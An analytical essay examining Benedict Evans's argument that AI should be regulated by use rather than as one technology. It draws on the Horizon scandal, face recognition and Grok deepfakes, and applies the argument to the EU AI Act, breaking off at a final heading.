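# Benedict Evans's case against regulating "AI" as one thing

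## Who Benedict Evans is and how he thinks about regulating technology

Benedict Evans is an independent technology analyst who writes essays, a weekly newsletter and a twice-yearly presentation on where the technology industry is going. His main argument about AI policy is that "AI" is too general a category for a law, much as "databases" or "spreadsheets" would be, and that legislators should write rules for particular uses instead. On his website, Evans asks whether anyone can write laws for a technology that different industries will use for entirely different purposes and that may change completely every 18 months.

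Evans's argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of rule. A use-based rule governs something people do, such as granting mortgages, whatever technology they use. A bank that rejects applicants on illegal grounds breaks such a rule whether it relies on a neural network, a spreadsheet or a clerk. A model-based rule governs an AI model itself, before anyone has chosen a use for it. An example would be a duty to test every large model for dangerous abilities before release. Evans favours use-based rules, for reasons that go back to his essays about social networks, app stores and gig work.

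### Career and interests

Evans started in 1999 as a junior analyst on technology companies' stock-market listings. He later worked in strategy and business development at the phone company Orange, the British broadcaster Channel 4 and NBC Universal, according to the Computer History Museum's *Benedict Evans* page. In early 2014 he announced that he was joining Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Silicon Valley venture-capital firm. There he continued to analyse the industry in public for a large audience. Elmer-DeWitt (2014), in *Mobile is eating the world*, reported that one slideshow was downloaded 100,000 times within days.

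He stayed six years and moved back to London at the start of 2020. In an interview that year for *The Entrepreneurs Report*, the law firm Wilson Sonsini's bulletin on start-up financing, he said he was doing freelance projects and consulting. He was also spending a day or two a week with the venture firm Mosaic Ventures and a couple of days a month with another start-up investor, Entrepreneur First. According to Leslie's *How To Think About AI and Jobs*, Evans has since moved to New York. His newsletter, which he began in 2013, goes to nearly 200,000 people. In *Presentations*, he offers his slide decks for download, the most recent of which is *AI Questions* from November 2026, and lists companies he has presented for, including Alphabet, Amazon, Axa, L'Oréal and Vodafone.

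So he has interests here that readers may want to weigh, though having them doesn't refute his arguments. Venture firms own shares in young technology companies, which pay for compliance out of small budgets, and he writes about regulatory cases involving Google and Amazon. Mosaic Ventures' *People* page still listed him as a venture partner in June 2026, and the firm reprinted his main essay on regulation on its blog as *What tech regulation can teach us*.

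### The car comparison

In *Regulating technology*, a 2020 essay that Mosaic reprinted, Evans starts from the size of the industry. Four billion people had a smartphone by then, about three quarters of the world's adults, and once everyone is online, society's existing problems appear in software too. All companies must obey employment, accounting and criminal law. A few industries, such as banking, airlines and oil refining, also have their own laws because they raise special and important questions. Evans expected technology to become one of those industries.

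But he thinks such law has no single object. When people say that governments regulate "banks", they are referring to rules on credit cards, mortgages, futures and the money supply, each of which needs different tools and expertise. De La Rue, which prints banknotes, is good at making them hard to forge, but that skill doesn't help in checking whether a borrower can afford a mortgage.

Cars have been Evans's favourite example for years. The word "cars" covers many problems that have little to do with one another. A government can order Ford to build safer cars with lower emissions, and punish it for cutting corners. But it can't usefully order an end to all accidents, or gasoline that doesn't burn, because no engineer knows how to supply either. Cars also cause congestion and parking problems, which Ford can't solve. Someone else has to build the bike lanes, and voters decide whether to pay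 for them with a tax on cars. Criminals use cars too, which Evans treats as a matter for the police and social policy.

Speed is an awkward item on Evans's list. He says governments set speed limits but don't build them into cars, yet a manufacturer could fit a limiter. Leaving speed to drivers and traffic police is a choice about who should be responsible, and a legislature could change it, whereas no legislature can do anything about gasoline. Evans treats the two cases as the same, but telling someone who proposes a rule that the maker can't fix the problem is very different from telling them that we have chosen not to make the maker fix it.

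Some car rules also resemble model-based rules. Safety and emissions standards apply to the car as a product, before anyone has decided where to drive it. The comparison supports taking each harm separately and asking who is in a position to reduce it, which will sometimes be the manufacturer.

Evans used the car analogy mainly against the slogan "break them up". Competition tends to produce better cars, he argued, but governments didn't rely on it to cut emissions, and splitting up General Motors wouldn't have reduced traffic. Similarly, a new owner for Instagram might give advertisers a better deal without keeping self-harm content away from teenage girls.

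### Trade-offs and who pays for them

Even a well-aimed rule has drawbacks, and it often works against some other public goal. Evans recounts a conference of European competition regulators at which the head of one agency described ordering a technology company to do something that the privacy regulator then told it on no account to do. Both regulators had a point, since competition regulators want data to move easily between rival services and privacy regulators want to restrict that movement. He sees the same kind of conflict in food, where low prices compete with sustainable supply, and in housing, where rising values benefit owners but raise prices for buyers.

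Evans calls regulation "a regressive tax" because small firms pay proportionately more to comply. He cites a chart of American retail banks in which the burden of compliance rises as the bank gets smaller. He also recalls that the London investment bank where he began in 1999 had 900 people and one compliance officer, and says it might now have a hundred compliance officers. In a later essay, *The regulator's puzzle*, he argues that rules also favour established companies because they know how to work the system and because regulators define new businesses in terms of old ones. As an example, he cites the long American argument over whether a cryptocurrency is a "security", a classification that might remove half the genuine reasons for using one.

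The bank figures are good evidence that compliance burdens small firms more than large ones, though a legislature can reduce that effect by exempting firms below a certain size. The figures are not evidence for Evans's larger claim that regulation slows innovation. He doesn't treat these drawbacks as decisive, because in his account people accept them in exchange for safer food, safer flights or less pollution.

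### Three kinds of "no"

The people best placed to warn legislators that a proposed rule is badly aimed are often the people it would regulate. Evans took this up in *When tech says 'no'* in 2023, after reading proposals to amend Britain's surveillance law that he said would have let the authorities block security fixes. Every industry objects to every new rule, so policymakers discount the objections. Evans thinks they are wrong to discount all of them equally, because "no" can mean quite different things.

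When a company objects to a proposed rule, it usually just doesn't like the idea. The EU's Digital Services Act requires marketplaces that can ban people to give them due process and a right of appeal, so that Airbnb, for example, can't arbitrarily cut off a host's income. Airbnb may find this bureaucratic, but it can comply and its product will be fine.

Sometimes "no" means that the rule will do serious damage its drafters haven't noticed. Evans's example is AB5, a 2019 California law meant to turn gig workers, especially Uber drivers, into employees. He leaves open whether that was a good aim. By his account, legislators drafted the law so broadly, despite many warnings, that it in effect banned freelance work, and they then scrambled to exempt more than 100 professions.

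And sometimes it means that nobody knows how to do what the government wants. For 25 years politicians have asked for encrypted messaging that the police can read and hostile states can't. Engineers keep replying that any way in for the police would also let hostile states in. Politicians usually respond by telling the engineers to work it out, which Evans's old boss Marc Andreessen called "nerd harder".

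Nick Heer liked the classification but thought Evans had been too easy on companies. In *Pants on Fire*, a post on his technology blog Pixel Envy, he argued that large firms often lie about which "no" they mean, presenting an inconvenience as a catastrophe. When Calgary proposed rules for ride-hailing in 2015, Uber called them "unworkable". The city gave way on one point and passed the rest, and Uber has operated there ever since. Apple spent years opposing repair laws, arguing that people would hurt themselves replacing batteries, then supported one, with caveats, while selling the same type of battery. Heer's last example is Amazon and a Californian law on warehouse quotas, which the state enacted in 2021 despite lobbying against it.

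The criticism is mostly right. Calgary and Apple are clear examples of a company predicting harm that it could in fact avoid. Amazon is a weaker one, since Heer cites no specific prediction that failed and says himself that it is too early to judge the law. The three examples show that a legislator can't tell which category an objection belongs in by listening to the company, though they don't show that the categories are wrong. Evans grants that nobody can take these objections at face value, but he offers no other way to sort them.

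Heer does offer one, which is to see whether independent experts say the same. It works well for encryption, where he and Evans agree. It works less well for another of Evans's examples, the Canadian law requiring Google and Meta to pay newspapers for links, because the critics Evans cites came mostly from the technology and media industries, which both had money at stake. It will be least useful where nearly everyone who understands a system works for the company selling it.

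Heer also called the car comparison apt "though bungled". American carmakers disputed the safety laws of the 1960s, safety features hadn't sold well without them, and the rate of deaths and serious injuries has since fallen. "Bungled" seems harsh, because Evans had already listed safety among the things a government can demand of a carmaker. Still, the history usefully adds an example of manufacturers saying "no" to a problem that was theirs to fix.

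### How far the rules reach

By 2024 Evans had noticed that his readers, most of whom work in technology, hardly engaged with anything he wrote about regulation. In *Who cares about tech regulation?*, he suggested that they were right not to, because most of these laws barely affect most people in the industry. Of the several thousand companies started in Silicon Valley each year, very few are social networks and not many more depend on advertising, so content moderation rules and much of privacy law don't affect most of them. Even within a very large company, a law may matter only to certain teams. An EU order to make messaging apps work with one another is a big deal for Apple's iMessage team but doesn't affect the people designing its chips. Evans extends his car comparison by likening Google and Apple to General Motors and Ford in the 1950s, and many other technology firms to Lockheed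 or DuPont, which were also manufacturers but had little reason to think about car safety standards.

Web traffic is weak evidence for this, since people ignore plenty of things that affect them, but the reasoning about which companies fall under which law holds up without it. The claim is about people who work in technology, though, and a law on self-harm content could affect almost no programmers and still matter a great deal to teenagers.

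The essay also seems to conflict with the complaint about regressive costs. If most start-ups never notice these laws, the laws can't be holding most start-ups back. Both claims can be true only if the burden depends on how widely a legislature draws the rule. For example, a database company is unaffected by a duty on messaging apps, but a duty on everyone who uses a common technology would reach both kinds of company. Evans doesn't draw that conclusion in the essay, but he does name AI as the main current example of a change that reaches the whole industry, and contrasts it with regulation, which he thinks doesn't.

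Evans does not oppose regulation itself. In 2020 he wrote that the industrial world had worked out, some time between 1850 and 1900, that it needed to regulate industry, and had argued ever since about how and how much. In *The regulator's puzzle* he advises governments to regulate technology competently, with permanent staff who know the subject, as they already do for airlines and medicine. He wants regulation to move faster than the EU's case against Google Shopping, which opened in 2010 and ended in 2017, but more slowly than AB5.

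He is even open to fairly general rules. He saw Senator Elizabeth Warren's principle that the owner of a platform may not compete on it as another AB5, since it would ban Google Maps from Android phones. But he added that one bad formulation didn't discredit the approach, and he could imagine a single right of appeal covering Airbnb, Amazon's marketplace and Apple's App Store. He kept asking which body should handle which problem. He thought online payday lending probably belonged with the financial regulator. AI bias in mortgage approvals was harder, and he left open whether the financial regulator should build its own expertise in AI or borrow it from a central digital agency. Under either arrangement, the financial regulator would still oversee mortgages.

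## The argument that "AI" is the wrong thing to regulate

Evans first applied this way of thinking to AI in 2019, when governments from cities up to the EU were considering rules on face recognition. In *Face recognition and AI ethics*, he wrote that the challenge was to find "the right level of abstraction", meaning whether a rule should target a tool, an industry or a particular use. His example was Bernie Madoff, the New York financier who ran a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money. When it collapsed, the place to intervene was financial services, and nobody said that Excel needed tighter regulation or that Madoff's landlord should have spotted the fraud. Evans likewise doubted that one law could sensibly cover unlocking a phone with your face, turning yourself into a kitten on screen, spotting loyalty-card holders in a supermarket and deciding where the police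 may use cameras.

That essay dealt mostly with one technique. By January 2024, a year after ChatGPT took off, he was saying the same of the whole field. In *AI will just be software...unless it kills us all*, an interview with the marketing publication Contagious, he said that a law on "AI" would be like a law on spreadsheets, or like blaming Microsoft for the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX because FTX had a spreadsheet. He made the argument most fully that March in *The problem of AI ethics*, which he built around a British miscarriage of justice. He seems not to have changed his mind since. According to Summify's *Why Everyone Is Wrong About AI (Including You)*, a machine-made summary of a 2025 podcast, he again compared regulating AI to regulating databases or spreadsheets.

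Evans doesn't lay the argument out in steps, but it needs roughly these:

1. Software does harm in a particular use, through the people and institutions that rely on it.
2. The uses have little in common, and judging them takes different kinds of expertise.
3. Legislators should put a rule where somebody can correct the failure.
4. So a law on "AI" is in the wrong place, as a law on databases would be.

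The argument depends heavily on its third step, because the party that can correct a failure varies from case to case and is sometimes the company that made the software. The first step leaves out dangers a model might pose before anyone has chosen a use for it. Evans himself wrote in June 2026 that American restrictions on new models were incoherent, but that it was reasonable to do something about the cyber threats.

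### Horizon and the courts

In the late 1990s the Post Office installed Horizon, a point-of-sale system built by Fujitsu. Almost at once postmasters, most of them self-employed shopkeepers, began reporting cash shortfalls, and the Post Office prosecuted them for theft. Evans says courts convicted close to a thousand people over 15 years, many more settled after false accusations, and at least four killed themselves. The public inquiry's first report, in July 2025, said the number of suicides may be 13 or more. The software had bugs that could create false shortfalls. Some people at Fujitsu and the Post Office knew this, yet staff from both testified in court that the system worked and that only theft could explain the losses.

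Evans retells this in the language people now use about AI. A computer running software that was hard to diagnose "decided" that money was missing, and the Post Office accepted this. But this was 1970s technology, and nobody proposed "Database Ethics" or a "SQL Regulator" (SQL is the standard database query language). He blames the two organisations for refusing to acknowledge the bugs, and the courts for failing to test the evidence.

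Evans is right about the SQL regulator. The same bug in a shop's stock system would have meant an afternoon of recounting. Horizon's bugs ruined people because the Post Office could make postmasters cover a shortfall and could prosecute them itself, and an inspector of database software would have had no authority over either.

Evans puts FTX beside Horizon, but the suppliers' roles were different. FTX had a spreadsheet with eight different balance sheets. Microsoft couldn't have known that, and had no business checking. Fujitsu ran Horizon for a single customer, had records of its faults and sent witnesses to court. Both cases count against regulating the general technology, but only FTX counts against holding the supplier responsible.

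The courts deserve more attention than Evans gives them, because their failure involved a general rule about computers. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament repealed it in 1999 on the Law Commission's advice, and the repeal took effect in April 2000, as Horizon was spreading through post offices. Judges then returned to an old presumption that a machine was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. A postmaster therefore had to point to a fault in Horizon, but the other side held the fault records. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it found that the Post Office had failed to disclose what it knew about Horizon's faults.

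Evans's example is somewhat weakened by how broad the presumption was, since it applied to computers of every kind in every sort of criminal trial. The obvious fix is to require whoever relies on a computer record to show that it is reliable. That rule would be just as broad, and it would also protect a defendant against a faulty neural network. But it belongs in the law of evidence, where a court can act on it, as Evans would predict. A broad rule can be appropriate if the same failure recurs in the same institution.

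It isn't clear that section 69 would have saved many postmasters. In *R v Shephard*, a shoplifting case from 1993, the House of Lords held that a store detective could vouch for a shop's tills without being a computer expert. The Post Office would have had no trouble finding witnesses to vouch for Horizon. Prosecutors who disclosed faults, and judges who asked about them, would probably have helped more. Evans made a similar point in 2019 about the car-rental firm Hertz, whose systems wrongly reported cars as stolen and got customers arrested. In the case he describes, it mattered that the police officer who stopped the driver knew a database could be wrong and had the authority to check.

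### How much the uses share

Evans gave his best illustration of unrelated uses in early 2024, when Google was in trouble over the content its Gemini model generated. He wrote that people would spend years arguing about what a chatbot or image generator should refuse to show, and that none of it would bear on how to test generative AI for discovering multiple sclerosis drugs. Even a single technique can have uses this varied. Megvii, a Chinese face-recognition company that had 106 of the country's cities as customers in 2019, listed uses in its share prospectus including policing, identifying lost elderly people, dispatching lifts and catching tenants who illegally sublet.

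The 2019 essay's account of how machine learning goes wrong is also good evidence for the other side. Engineers give a system thousands of photographs with skin cancer and thousands without, and it finds statistical differences between the two sets instead of following written rules. Dermatologists tend to put a ruler beside a cancer for scale, so the system may learn to recognise rulers. Similarly, a system for predicting gas turbine failures could pick up a bias against readings from one manufacturer's sensors. And because these systems produce probabilities, a careless interface can present a probable result as a certain one. Evans calls such problems fundamental to machine learning and says they are not specific to data about people.

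So a medical inspector and a power-station engineer have to ask some of the same questions, such as what was in the training data and how sure the system needs to be before anyone acts on it. Answering them still takes knowledge of the particular field, since only someone who knows dermatology can explain the ruler. The overlap supports common testing standards and a shared pool of experts, but not a single law.

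Evans's main comparison is between AI and databases. He likes the computer scientist Larry Tesler's remark that AI is whatever doesn't work yet, and a slide in *AI eats the world* (Evans, 2025) labels databases "super-human memory" in 1975 and plain software in 2025. He recalls that in the 1970s and early 1980s, people wrote many books about their fears that databases would build society's prejudices into machinery, or that governments and companies would use them to track everyone.

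They also passed laws, which Evans leaves out. The US Privacy Act of 1974 controls the records that federal agencies keep about people and look up by name or number, and lets people see and correct their own. Congress found in the Act that computers had greatly magnified the possible harm to privacy. Britain's Data Protection Act of 1984 went further by covering personal data on computers in private companies as well as public bodies. It made most users of such data register with a new official, and set common principles for things like accuracy, security and how long to keep data.

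Neither is really a law on databases, since a database of spare parts falls outside both. But they don't fit Evans's preferred pattern either. The British Act put banks, hospitals and shops under one set of principles and one registrar, and it depended on the technology, since it covered a list of names on a computer but not the same list on paper cards. Evans partly accepts this approach. He says some worries about face recognition are "really about databases": where an organisation stores the data, who has access and whether you can have it deleted. He also grants that governments can require a right to see or delete the data.

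The history suggests a more limited conclusion than his. Computers had made handling information about people easier and more dangerous in almost every industry, so legislators wrote a general law about that one activity. Anyone who wants a general law on AI has to name a comparable activity. Making automated decisions about people and producing fake images of them are plausible candidates. "AI" by itself isn't, for a reason Evans gave in March 2026, when Meta and YouTube lost a lawsuit over "addictive" design. He wrote that "addictive" didn't identify anything specific that a company could decide to do or not do, and asked how the next company would avoid being sued.

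### When scale changes the act

In April 2024, a month after the Horizon essay, Evans qualified his comparison. *AI and problems of scale* begins with a 1930s detective story by Georges Simenon, in which Inspector Maigret has the telephone exchange hold a call from a nightclub until he can get there and listen in. We accept the police listening to one call at a time, with a warrant, but not to all calls all the time. Evans concludes that "a change in scale can itself be a change in principle".

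His other examples also involve technology doing something familiar on a much larger scale. Nobody minds a wanted poster on a patrol car's dashboard, but he asks whether people would feel the same about cameras on every patrol car that check each face within a hundred yards against a national list of warrants. Fake nudes have been around as long as the web, but a schoolboy can now load photographs of 50 or 500 classmates into a model and make thousands of fakes at home. People once told the music industry that the file-sharing service Napster was just like mix tapes, and recorded-music revenue then fell by more than half between 2000 and 2014.

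A newer example comes from *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, a Complex Systems podcast about AI and surveillance. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crimes unit, receives about 4 million reports of suspicious activity a year and reads almost none of them. If software can read them all for almost no money, a report that once sat unread could start an investigation, even though the reporting rules haven't changed.

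The legal examples mostly support more rules on how technology is used, rather than on the technology itself. Evans cites *United States v. Jones* (2012), in which, as he describes it, the Supreme Court held that police need a warrant to put a GPS tracker on a suspect's car, though they could follow him without one. This simplifies the case. The majority relied on the fact that officers had physically interfered with the car, while justices writing separately raised concerns about long-term tracking. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) fits his point better, because the court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week of someone's phone-location records. That rule restricts the police and doesn't regulate how phones are built.

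A rule can restrict a technology and still be specific to a use, as Evans's most extreme example shows. American law bars the federal firearms agency from keeping gun records in a searchable database, so its staff have to search by hand. Legislators disliked the automation itself, but they banned it only for one agency and one kind of record. Evans points out that a private company in the same country checks driving licences for bars and nightclubs against a blacklist of tens of thousands of people.

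Fake nudes are harder to handle this way. With Horizon, Madoff or a police camera, an institution stands between the software and the victim, and a regulator or court can deal with that institution. Millions of strangers can make fake nudes at home, without any such institution. Police can prosecute some of them, but whoever runs the image generator can stop far more. Evans wants rules placed where somebody can correct the failure, and by that standard part of the responsibility moves to the generator's maker.

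### What a maker can do

Evans came close to saying so in January 2026, when Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was producing fake nudes of real people on request. He wrote that preventing this entirely might be impossible, "but companies have to try". Two weeks later he cited a *New York Times* study suggesting that Grok may have produced several million such images. He was criticising a company and didn't propose a law. Still, he expected companies to try to prevent this misuse, whereas nobody would tell Microsoft that it had to try to stop people from falsifying balance sheets in Excel.

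Britain's response shows how awkward it is to draft a rule for this. UnHerd (2026) noted that making and sharing such images was already illegal when the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, proposed to ban companies from supplying tools "designed to create" them. Her proposal would regulate tools, but according to their purpose. It should cover an app that only undresses people in photographs, but it is much less clear whether it would cover a general chatbot that can also do so.

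The existing law had a gap as well. The Online Safety Act treats an AI-made picture posted on a social network the same as one a person made, as Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* explains, so Ofcom, the communications regulator, could investigate X, Musk's social network. But it couldn't investigate xAI, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, because the chatbot as xAI supplied it had no search function and no way for users to share things with one another. Parliament had written the law to cover particular types of service, and the new product didn't fit any of them. Evans doesn't consider that someone has to keep checking specific rules for gaps like this.

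Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai, opposes holding model makers responsible for misuse more firmly than Evans does. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted on his blog, Howard argues that a model's creator can't ensure that nobody ever uses it for harm, any more than the developer of a web browser or a calculator can. He argues that if the law made creators liable, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could build such tools. He wants governments to regulate applications in high-risk areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

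Howard's point about liability is strong for models that anyone can download and alter, because the creator loses control of them on release. It is weaker for a chatbot that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can refuse requests and change the software quickly. To "ensure that a model is never harmful" is also a very high bar. Carmakers can't ensure that nobody crashes, yet governments still require brakes. In his remark about Grok, Evans asks only for an effort, which a company like xAI can plainly make.

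François Chollet, who created the Keras software library for building neural networks, makes the comparison closest to Evans's. Willison (2023) quotes him saying that the technology needs regulation no more than databases or transistors do, and that a cap on a model's size or computing power would be "pointless" and wouldn't age well. Governments have put limits on electronics, however. In 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, was fast enough to fall under American export controls meant for supercomputers, and the government soon had to raise the threshold. This supports Chollet's point that such limits age badly, although a limit that needs regular updating may still be useful between updates.

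Chollet allows two exceptions. One is the reckless deployment of harmful applications, which he would treat like any other software. The other is monopolistic behaviour by the companies that provide language models, which would mean regulating the provider however its customers use the product. Howard makes no such exception in the passage Willison quotes, where he worries that regulation itself would leave AI to big companies. Evans argued in 2020 that competition law won't solve social problems, but this is compatible with Chollet's view because Chollet treats monopoly as a problem in its own right.

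All three men compare AI to tools that are everywhere and that no one company controls. In the Contagious interview, Evans was less sure that this would be true of AI. He said it would be ridiculous to ask how many databases there are, because nobody knows even how many their own company has. AI might turn out like databases, or it might end up as a handful of giant, expensive models with everything else plugged into them. In the second case, a rule on a few makers would reach thousands of uses at once, which no rule on spreadsheets could do. By January 2026 he was calling the models "commodities", meaning that no company could rely on its model to keep rivals away. A regulator can still find the makers of a commodity if there are only five of them, even though the word makes models sound more like spreadsheets.

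## The argument applied to the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act looks like the kind of law Evans objects to, a single regulation on artificial intelligence for every industry in 27 countries. He published *The problem of AI ethics* in March 2024, the month the European Parliament voted for the Act. He pointed out that we don't have "one omnibus law" covering how General Motors treats its dealers, teenage drink-driving and the security of oil supplies. But he doesn't name the Act in that essay or in his other main essays on regulation.

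Evans does name other EU laws. In *When tech says "no"*, he criticised early drafts of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, because they would have made messaging apps connect to "any" outside service, including spammers and intelligence agencies. He also credited the EU with listening when the industry objected. He may have discussed the AI Act in April 2024, when Ben Thompson interviewed him for the newsletter Stratechery about American and European approaches to regulation. ICLE, Mikołaj Barczentewicz's think tank, reports in *Mikołaj Barczentewicz Cited in Benedict Evans' Newsletter on EU Digital Regulation Reform* that the newsletter linked to a post in which Barczentewicz argues that the EU's digital reforms miss the root causes of "unaccountable scope creep", but the link doesn't show that Evans agrees. Any verdict on the AI Act has to come from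 applying Evans's argument to it, and he might not accept the result.

### How the Act is organised

The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its parts apply from different dates. It bans a short list of practices. For example, companies may not scrape photographs from the web to build face-recognition databases, or use software to infer employees' emotions except for medical or safety reasons. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current wording.

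Heavier duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift, that already needs an outside safety check, or because its intended purpose appears on a list called Annex III. The list covers particular uses in eight areas, including education, employment, policing and essential services. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list as exhaustive. The Commission can add uses within the eight areas, but adding a ninth area would require new legislation.

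Companies also have to label deepfakes and tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. These transparency duties apply from 2 August 2026, according to the law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

The remaining duties fall on the developers of general-purpose AI models, however customers use the models. Every such developer has to do some paperwork, with exceptions for open-source releases, and developers of models with "systemic risk" have to do much more. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic steps (floating-point operations). These duties have applied since August 2025.

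### Evans's examples under the Act

Evans's examples of how people will use AI range from parole to wind turbines, and the Act distinguishes among them about as much as he does.

| Evans's example | Position under the Act | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parole | High-risk, sometimes banned | Predicting reoffending is a listed use. The Act bans predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits. |
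| Mortgages | High-risk | Assessing a person's creditworthiness is a listed use. |
| Marking school tests | High-risk if the marks count towards a final grade | Evaluating learning outcomes is a listed use. |
| Spotting shoplifters | High-risk if the system matches faces against a database | Remote biometric identification is a listed use. |
| Wind-turbine blades | Not high-risk | Improving a design is neither a listed use nor a safety function. |
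| Drug discovery | Exempt if the system is purely for research, otherwise not high-risk | The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, and drug discovery isn't a listed use. |

Small differences in purpose can change whether a system is high-risk. A mortgage lender's scoring system is high-risk because it assesses a person. Under the draft guidelines, a system that assesses a company from its balance sheet isn't, even if the owner personally backs the loan. The mortgage system stays high-risk even if a loan officer approves each decision, because the European Commission holds that human involvement can't change what a system is for.

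Providers can claim an exemption for a system that does only a narrow or preparatory task, such as sorting parole applications into folders. They have to document the claim and register the system, and they can't claim the exemption if the system profiles people. In education, the European Commission would exempt a program that only averages a pupil's marks. It doesn't count a language app as high-risk if people use it by choice and it leads to no certificate.

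Shoplifting is the most awkward case. The Act's ban on live face recognition in public places applies only to law enforcement, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls it "narrowly tailored". A shopping centre that checks faces against a list of known thieves would normally be using a high-risk system. A camera that notices somebody putting a bottle in a coat, without identifying anyone, seems to fall outside the high-risk list. But the Act also treats emotion recognition as high-risk, and defines it to include inferring people's intentions from biometric data. Cameras advertised as able to spot someone about to steal could therefore be high-risk.

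The heading that covers the shop's face matching also covers software for finding public figures in a media archive, which is one of the examples in the European Commission's *Biometrics* guidance. This grouping supports Evans's doubts about a single law on face recognition.

The Act's treatment of wind-turbine blades became clearer in 2026, when legislators added a clause under which software used only for purposes such as "performance optimisation" isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. Software for designing a more efficient blade therefore doesn't count as a safety component, but software that decides when to stop a turbine in a storm might.

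### What is left of the objection

The Act avoids Evans's simplest objection, that "AI" is too broad a category to regulate, because its heavy duties depend on how a system is used. It also divides supervision roughly as he would. The national financial supervisor normally oversees the AI that banks use in lending, while data-protection authorities or similarly independent bodies oversee the AI used in policing and the courts.

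Evans's argument is stronger against the Act's high-risk duties. The provider of a parole tool and the provider of an exam marker have the same basic obligations to run a risk-management process, examine their data for bias, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Both also have to reduce the remaining risk until it is "acceptable". The same standard therefore applies to the risk of keeping someone in prison who should be free and the risk of giving a 12-year-old the wrong mark in geography. For most of the listed uses, the provider checks its own compliance, so it also makes the first judgement about what is acceptable.

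The common duties leave room for differences between fields. Training data has to suit the system's purpose and the setting where people will use it, so a parole board and a school would need different data. A general law can also require every provider to look for the training-data problems that, as Evans grants, arise in any field. The detailed answers were supposed to come from technical standards, but these are late. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, acknowledges that late standards and slow national preparations had made compliance "heavier than expected". If Evans is right, standards for so many fields will be hard to write, though committees are often slow for other reasons.

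Article 4 is the rule in the Act that best fits Evans's description, because it applies to AI in general. It originally required everyone who supplies or professionally uses an AI system to ensure that their staff, who would include engineers designing turbine blades, had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". In 2026 legislators weakened this to a duty to *support* literacy, after concluding that a strict rule didn't suit every kind of company and burdened small ones.

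The Act also misses harms that involve other technology. It covers systems that "infer" how to produce their outputs, and legislators explained in the preamble that this excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Horizon would have fallen outside the Act. So would a lender's spreadsheet with unfair weights typed in by hand, although discrimination law would still apply to it. Limiting a duty about training data to systems that have training data makes sense, but it is harder to see why duties on record-keeping and human oversight should apply only to the systems the Act covers, since the postmasters badly needed both.

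Critics usually complain about the burden instead. In *The Strange Kafka World of the EU AI Act*, Garicano describes a start-up building an AI tutor that has to produce impact assessments and certificates, undergo audits and monitor its product throughout its life. At least 50 authorities will enforce the law, which he wants the EU to repeal. *The EU AI Act*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends it as proportionate, arguing that people need good reason to trust AI that looks for cancer or assesses whether a convicted person will reoffend. The two pieces are about different uses, and many duties that seem excessive for a tutor seem like the minimum for a system that helps keep people in prison. That is a good argument for varying the duties more than the Act does.

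The single market is a better reason for having one law, and Evans doesn't discuss it. Without the Act, each of the 27 member states could have written its own rules on credit scoring, hiring software and exam marking. A small company selling across Europe would then have had far more rules to read, and Evans worries particularly about compliance costs for small companies.

### An engine without a use

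The general-purpose chapter is harder to reconcile with Evans's argument, because its duties apply before a customer has chosen a use. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French AI developer Mistral, objected to it while negotiators were still drafting the Act. In a passage that Willison quotes, Mensch describes a foundation model, the term then used for a general-purpose model, as the engine behind an application, and argues that "we cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage". He compares it to the programming language C, which governments don't regulate even though people can write malware in it, because they ban the malware instead.

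Mensch was defending his own business, but France, Germany and Italy also sought weaker rules to protect their developers, according to *The AI Act Moves Closer to Approval*. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The EU's AI Act* (2023) reports that the talks stalled over these models before negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023.

The comparison with engines works against him, because the EU does regulate engines separately. A manufacturer of diesel engines for diggers and generators needs emissions approval for the engines before selling them. It also has to give the companies that build the machines the information they need to install the engines correctly.

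The comparison with C is better, but a programmer can read the language's specification and the code she has written in it. A trained model's behaviour comes from data and adjustments that usually only its developer has seen. Suppose a small company turns a general chatbot into a product that scores mortgage applicants for a bank. The company then becomes the provider of a high-risk system, as Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) explains. Its duties include looking for bias and explaining the system's limits to the bank, but it didn't train the model and can't inspect the training data.

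The Act therefore requires the developer to give companies that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do, and to meet their own obligations. The developer must also keep documentation for regulators on matters such as the model's design and training. A large bank could perhaps demand the information it needs in a contract, but a ten-person start-up that buys access online doesn't have the bargaining power to do that, so a model-based rule helps a small company comply with a use-based one. The model-based rule also fits Evans's principle of putting the duty on somebody who can correct the failure.

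This is a convincing reply to Mensch about sharing information, but it doesn't justify the duties for models with systemic risk. Developers of those models must test for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A mortgage company doesn't need its supplier to do all this. Those duties depend on the separate claim that the most capable models can do serious harm on a large scale, whichever product people build with them.

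Mistral also got some of what it wanted. Developers who release a model openly are exempt from most of the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk, and Mistral has released many models that way. In July 2025 Mensch joined other executives in asking for a two-year pause in the Act. The same month Mistral agreed to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which suggests it found the duties unwelcome but manageable.

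### Motor-car law in 1910

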